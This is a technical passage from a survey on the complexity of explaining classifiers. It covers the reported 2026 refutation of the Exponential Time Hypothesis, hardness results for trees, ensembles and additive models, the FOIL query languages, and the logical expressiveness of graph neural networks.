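For a quarter of a century, many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps.

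The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another, found by an internal Claude model. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the running time is

2^(n · log log n / √(log n)),

and this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

The running time is still far larger than a polynomial, so P versus NP and NP versus Σ₂ᵖ both remain open. Every entry in the table above rests on the same assumptions as before. The algorithm also doesn't speed up NP problems in general, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for instance, adds so many variables that the speedup disappears.

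The algorithm won't help anyone explain a real network faster either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate that the algorithm does something cleverer than trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Researchers lose a precise estimate of how slow the hard queries must be. NP-hardness alone would allow an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps. ETH ruled this out for checking a sufficient reason on an MLP, because a formula with n variables turns into an MLP with n features. But Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older, weaker assumption gives nearly the same bounds. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, no algorithm can solve satisfiability in 2^(m^c) steps, where m is the input length and c is any constant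 below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. By Brunner and colleagues' method, the hypothesis rules out checking sufficient reasons for MLPs in 2^(n^0.99) steps, and therefore in 2^√n.

The depth result is a separate case because its assumption is about the ladder. If ETH were true, the clique problem could not be fixed-parameter tractable, so even the lowest level of the ladder would contain intractable problems. Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, sets out this chain of implications, which runs from ETH through the ladder down to P ≠ NP. But the comparison of 6 and 36 layers requires level 10 to be separate from level 11, and nothing in the chain implies that, so the depth result loses no direct support.

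Bottesch could offer only what he calls weak evidence that neighbouring levels of the standard ladder differ. He shows that they differ when the machines can consult a suitably chosen oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions instantly, but such oracles can also separate classes that are equal without them. For the majority ladder, Fellows and colleagues left open how the levels above the first relate to the standard ones.

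One argument against the bottom of the ladder collapsing no longer holds, but nobody has shown that it does collapse. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, notes that ETH implies the clique problem is intractable but the converse is unknown, so the problem may well be intractable even though ETH is false. Molter then assumes this intractability and recovers many of the running-time bounds that researchers had derived from ETH.

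### Realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, including ones that would never occur. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) give the example of a decision tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. A few pixels might determine the tree's answer for every actual picture of a digit, but they would not be a sufficient reason if some picture of a cat shared those pixels and the tree labelled it differently.

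The natural remedy is to add a second model that detects realistic images, and to ignore every completion it rejects. But detecting realistic images can be much harder than telling a zero from a one, and may take a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove that the detector then dominates the difficulty of explaining the pair. Even if the tree tests just one pixel, checking a reason that leaves out that pixel means finding out whether the detector accepts any matching image with the pixel flipped, which is the same hard question that arises for MLPs. So the clear advantage of trees in the 2020 table depends on treating all inputs as equally relevant, or on having a simple detector.

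### Models that vote

Practitioners often combine many models and let them vote, as in a random forest of decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that all four queries are in the same complexity class for a large collection of trees as for an MLP, even if the trees are tiny. Several of the queries become easier when there are only a few trees, because a computer can go through every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations.

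Linear models lose their tractability more easily than trees do, because combining just two of them makes every query in the study intractable. For example, suppose one model accepts when a weighted sum is at least 1,000, the other accepts when it is at most 1,000, and the pair outputs yes only if both accept. Finding an accepted input then means finding weights that add up to exactly 1,000. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits. The single ranking that made perceptrons easy to explain doesn't help here.

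Bassan and colleagues also cover Shapley values, a popular method that scores each feature by its average effect on the output across all possible orders of revealing the features. If the features are independent, computing these scores takes polynomial time for a single tree but is #P-complete for a single linear classifier. This matches the counting row of the 2020 table.

### Features that are not yes or no

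Restricting every feature to 0 or 1 keeps the proofs clean, but real data include ages, prices and temperatures. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, report that for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks, the kind of feature makes no such difference to the complexity of explanations. It does matter for generalized additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results:

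f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ).

A perceptron is the special case in which every function is a straight line and a threshold turns the sum into a yes or no.

If each feature can take only a few values, a computer can tabulate all the functions. Finding the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason then takes polynomial time, however complicated the functions are. With continuous features, both remain easy to find if the functions are the usual smooth curves made of joined polynomials. If the functions are small neural networks or boosted trees, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete, because even finding the highest or lowest value of one function is hard. Studying these models only with yes-or-no features would miss this difficulty.

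Continuous features can also make a query easier. Deciding whether a feature ever affects the answer is coNP-complete when features take only a few fixed values, because the computer may have to search for a combination of values that falls just short of the threshold. With smooth curves over a continuous range, the same query takes polynomial time.

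## Using logic to question models and to measure what they can express

Each explainability query in the 2020 complexity table needed its own definition and algorithm, so a slightly different question, such as whether two rejected applicants share a sufficient reason, would need new ones. Database users avoid this problem by stating what they want to know in a language such as SQL and leaving the software to work out how to find it. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, including Pérez, 2021) proposed the same approach for classifiers. Its language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), lets a user state a question about a classifier without programming the search for its answer.

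FOIL is a form of first-order logic, which also underlies SQL. First-order logic starts with predicates, which are true or false of particular things, and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Two quantifiers, ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"), turn these into statements about everything under discussion. For example, ∀x ∃y Parent(y, x) means everyone has a parent. The order of the quantifiers matters, because ∃y ∀x Parent(y, x) means one person is the parent of everyone.

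### Questions for a bank's model

In FOIL, variables stand for inputs to a classifier with yes-or-no features, including partial inputs, in which unknown features have the value "?". There are only two basic predicates. Pos(x) is true if x is a complete input that the classifier accepts. The predicate x ⊆ y is true if y matches x on every feature whose value is known in x. For example, (1, 0, ?) ⊆ (1, 0, 1) is true, but (1, 0, ?) ⊆ (1, 1, 1) is false because the second feature differs.

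The paper's example is a bank that decides on loans using seven features: a stable job, age over 40, a previous loan, owning a house, having children, being married and having a criminal record. To find out whether the model could ever accept a married applicant without children, the user writes

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (?, ?, ?, ?, 0, 1, ?) ⊆ x).

In words, there is an accepted input whose fifth feature is 0 and whose sixth is 1.

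Longer questions use predicates that the user builds from the two basic ones. An input is complete if no other input contains it:

Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y).

A partial input y is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if y ⊆ x and every complete input that contains y gets the same answer as x. Also requiring that no smaller part of y has this property rules out superfluous features.

The test for bias starts from a list of protected features that the bank should not use, such as age and marital status. A model fails if two applicants differ only on protected features and the model accepts one but not the other:

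∃x ∃y (Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ Match(x, y) ∧ Pos(x) ∧ ¬Pos(y)).

Full(y) is necessary because Pos is false for every partial input, so an application with missing values would otherwise count as rejected. Match(x, y) means the two applicants agree on all unprotected features. FOIL cannot refer to a feature by name, so the user supplies two templates, here (0, ?, 0, 0, 0, ?, 0) and (1, ?, 1, 1, 1, ?, 1). Match(x, y) holds if every partial input contained in either template is contained in both x and y or in neither.

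Arenas and colleagues warn that this definition misses many kinds of unfairness. For instance, a model that ignores marital status would pass even if it relied on another feature that closely tracks marital status. The test can also be too strict, because one pair of applicants is enough to fail a model, even if nobody like them would ever apply.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

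A program could evaluate any FOIL query by trying every partial input, but there are 3ⁿ of them, so a practical method has to use the model's structure.

The loan question is easy to answer with a decision tree. The computer ignores every branch for applicants who have children or are unmarried, then checks whether any remaining path leads to a yes. The bias test is also easy on a tree. The computer only has to compare each yes leaf with each no leaf to see whether their paths conflict on an unprotected feature. If some pair has no conflict, the model is biased. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 such pairs.

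But even for decision trees, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given partial input can be completed into one that the tree accepts and would still accept if any single feature changed. This is a rather natural question, and a bank might ask it if it worries about decisions that depend on one mistyped entry.

The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a tree with one feature for each variable and one "switch" for each condition. The tree tests the switches in order. At the first switch that is off, it checks the matching condition, which involves only three variables, and outputs yes if the condition holds. If every switch is on, it outputs yes. When a partial input has every switch on and every variable unknown, the tree therefore accepts all of its completions. But turning off the fifth switch, for example, makes the output depend on the fifth condition. A completion is therefore stable exactly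 when its variables satisfy every condition, so a fast way to find stable completions would solve 3-SAT.

This query mixes the two quantifiers because it requires that there *is* a completion for which *every* change is harmless. Arenas and colleagues prove that queries with only one kind of quantifier take polynomial time on decision trees and on ordered decision diagrams, which test features in the same order on every path. The computer answers a query that uses only ∃ by searching for an example, as in the loan question, and one that uses only ∀ by searching for a counterexample.

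These simple queries cannot express much. With ∃ alone, a user cannot require an input to be complete, and so cannot ask for a rejected one. The researchers added three predicates: Full(x), which is true if x is complete, AllPos(x), which is true if the model accepts every completion of x, and AllNeg(x), which is true if it accepts none. With these, queries that use only ∀ can define sufficient reasons. Every query in the extended language that uses only one kind of quantifier takes polynomial time on perceptrons, but some are NP-hard on decision trees. One example is checking whether fixing some features from a given list is enough to guarantee that the model accepts. As with the smallest sufficient reason, perceptrons are easier than trees here because a single ranking of features by weight is enough to find the answer.

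Any fixed FOIL query, however its quantifiers alternate, can be evaluated in polynomial time on ordered decision diagrams that test every feature on every path and have bounded width. Bounded width means that no feature appears at more than k nodes in the diagram, for some fixed k. For example, a diagram of width 2 can check whether an even number of features are on, because two nodes per feature are enough to record whether the count so far is even or odd.

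This result is mostly of theoretical interest. The proof builds a larger diagram that reads all the query's variables side by side, then removes the quantifiers one by one. Each removal can increase the width from k to 2ᵏ, so a width of 3 could become 8, then 256, then 2²⁵⁶. No computer could store a diagram that wide, but the running time still counts as polynomial because these widths are constants for a fixed query and starting width.

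### The prototype

Arenas and colleagues implemented queries with one kind of quantifier. They trained 24 decision trees on random data, with 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves, and generated 60 random queries with up to four variables. On a cheap computer with 2 GB of memory, a query took 0.213 seconds on average and never more than 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the time most.

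The second test used a friendlier syntax and real data about school students. The researchers wrote 20 queries by hand and ran them on trees with up to 400 leaves that predicted whether a student would get good final grades. One query tested whether being male was enough on its own for a prediction of good grades, and another tested whether a student who drank heavily on weekdays could get that prediction. Each query took less than a second.

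The student data include numbers, which FOIL itself cannot handle, so the prototype splits each numerical feature at every threshold that appears in the tree or the query. If a tree tests whether age is at most 16 or at most 24, and the user asks about students aged 18 or under, only four ranges matter: up to 16, 17 to 18, 19 to 24, and over 24. Yes-or-no features can then record which range a student's age falls in. The prototype translates the tree into a decision diagram in a way that avoids the exponential growth a careless translation would cause.

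These experiments show that the easy queries are fast in practice as well as in theory. They did not test the hard queries or whether the answers helped anyone understand a model. The speed also doesn't extend to neural networks. The sample session in the paper appears to load an MLP as the bank's model, but for MLPs even evaluating ∃x Pos(x), which asks whether the model classifies any input as positive, is NP-hard.

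### What FOIL leaves out

FOIL cannot express SHAP scores, the widely used form of Shapley values. Computing a SHAP score requires counting the completions the model accepts for each of many sets of features, then taking a weighted sum of the counts. FOIL can express that an accepted completion exists, but it cannot count accepted completions or loop over sets of features. Arenas and colleagues left out counting and looping to keep the first version simple enough to analyse, and suggested adding them later.

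FOIL can also express that a sufficient reason has no superfluous features, but not that it is the smallest one. Checking for superfluous features only requires comparing a partial input with the parts it contains. Finding the smallest reason can require comparing one that uses features 1 and 2 with one that uses features 3, 4 and 5, and ⊆ cannot relate these because neither contains the other. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023) prove that no FOIL formula can express that a reason is the smallest, even for decision trees. They also prove that FOIL is too powerful in another sense, because for every level of the infinite series of complexity classes that starts with NP and Σ₂ᵖ, some FOIL query on decision trees is at least as hard as the problems at that level.

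Their replacement, DT-FOIL, in which Pérez was not involved, adds to FOIL a predicate that compares how many features two partial inputs specify. It also restricts quantifiers to the nodes and leaves of the tree, instead of all 3ⁿ partial inputs. DT-FOIL queries can be evaluated in polynomial time, but they still cannot pick out a smallest sufficient reason unless P equals NP. OPT-DT-FOIL therefore adds an operator that finds the best explanation under an ordering the user chooses. The user can ask for the smallest reason, for one that two applicants share, or for one that is minimal when gender is left out of the comparison.

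To answer such a query, the software uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true and is often fast, though it can be very slow in the worst case. The first call finds any explanation. Each later call looks for a better one, and the search ends when there is none. The search took seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. On trees trained to recognise handwritten digits, Arenas and colleagues found behaviour that an accuracy score would not reveal. Adding one white pixel to a picture of a 3 changed the answer, and flipping every pixel in a picture of an 8 did not.

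*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach beyond trees. Its language uses AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates and works for any kind of model on which both can be checked in polynomial time. For such models, checking whether a given explanation fits a fixed query takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, and finding a best explanation takes polynomially many. Trees and certain more compact logical circuits qualify, but MLPs do not, because checking AllPos for an MLP is the same coNP-complete problem as checking a sufficient reason.

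In *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) propose a language that can refer to a neural network's internal weights. The language adds sums to first-order logic and treats the network as a set of points joined by weighted links. They prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and simple neurons such as max(0, z), it can also express a large class of questions about inputs and outputs alone.

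### What graph neural networks can express

Before FOIL, Pérez had used first-order logic for a different purpose, to measure which properties a network can detect in its input. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that take a graph as input and have to answer yes or no for each node. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

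Every node starts with a vector that encodes its colour (or, in a molecule, its element). In each layer, every node receives its neighbours' vectors and updates its own:

new vector of v = COM(old vector of v, AGG(old vectors of v's neighbours)).

AGG is often just a sum, and COM is a layer of neurons. This is called message passing.

Suppose the network should pick out red nodes with at least two blue neighbours. Each node's vector has an entry that is 1 for blue nodes and 0 for the rest, so adding up the neighbours' entries gives the number s of blue neighbours. Let σ again cut numbers off at 0 and 1. Then b = σ(s − 1) is 1 if s is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. If r is 1 for red nodes and 0 for the rest, the next layer computes σ(r + b − 1), which is 1 only when both conditions hold.

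The same method works for any property built from colours, "not", "and", and "at least N neighbours have this property". Logicians call this language graded modal logic. Barceló and colleagues prove that it can express every property that first-order logic can express and a message-passing network can detect on every graph, whatever functions the network uses for AGG and COM.

A network with L layers carries information at most L steps, so it cannot detect whether a node is red and the graph has a green node somewhere. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, recolouring the last one green does not change the first node's vector. More layers would help with longer chains, but not if the green node is in a separate part of the graph.

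The remedy is a global readout, which adds up the vectors of all nodes in each layer and gives every node the total. For example, a network with readouts can find every red node for which some node outside its neighbours has at least two blue neighbours. The network marks all nodes with at least two blue neighbours, then counts the marks in the whole graph and among each node's neighbours. A red node has the property if the count among its neighbours is lower than the total. Barceló and colleagues prove that networks with readouts can detect every property expressible in C², the part of first-order logic that uses only two variables but can count ("at least N nodes …"). A single readout at the end is enough in theory, but the resulting network is much more complicated.

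They then tested whether training produces such networks, using 5,000 artificial graphs of 50 to 100 nodes. The first task was to pick out the red nodes in graphs that contain at least one blue node. A one-layer network with a readout was always right, even on graphs larger than any in training. On line-shaped graphs, a seven-layer network without a readout reached only 89% accuracy, while answering no every time would give about 80%. On random graphs, where most nodes are a few steps apart, it reached 96.5%.

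The harder tasks nested one condition inside another, and about half of all nodes were correct answers. Three-layer networks with readouts scored 100%, 90% and 80% on new graphs of similar size for one, two and three levels of nesting. Networks without readouts scored 83%, 70% and 64%. Readouts helped, but at two and three levels training did not find the perfect networks that the theorem guarantees exist. On a real benchmark of protein interactions, the readout did not help, and networks scored 95.4 with it and 97.5 without it. Many standard benchmarks may not need information from distant parts of the graph.

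The paper left open whether C² is also the limit for networks with readouts. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved that it is not in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*. Their example can be pictured as a tournament in which every player meets every other once and each link points from winner to loser. The network has to detect whether the results form a perfect ranking, meaning that whenever A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C. That rule involves three players, and no C² formula can express it. But the results form a perfect ranking exactly when all players have different numbers of wins, and a network with a readout can check that by counting.

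Hauke and Wałęga's network uses unusual functions, such as powers of 10. Funk and Kojelis (2026) show in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* that ordinary sums are enough. Their network counts links and two-step paths. With n players, a perfect ranking has n(n − 1)/2 links and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths, and no other graph has both counts. For three players, a ranking has one two-step path, while a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has three.

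Funk and Kojelis also prove that the extra power disappears if no node has more than some fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules or road networks. The first-order properties that these graph neural networks can detect are then exactly those expressible in graded modal logic extended with statements of the form "at least N nodes in the whole graph have this property". For graphs without such a limit, nobody has yet found a logic that matches the first-order properties the networks can detect.
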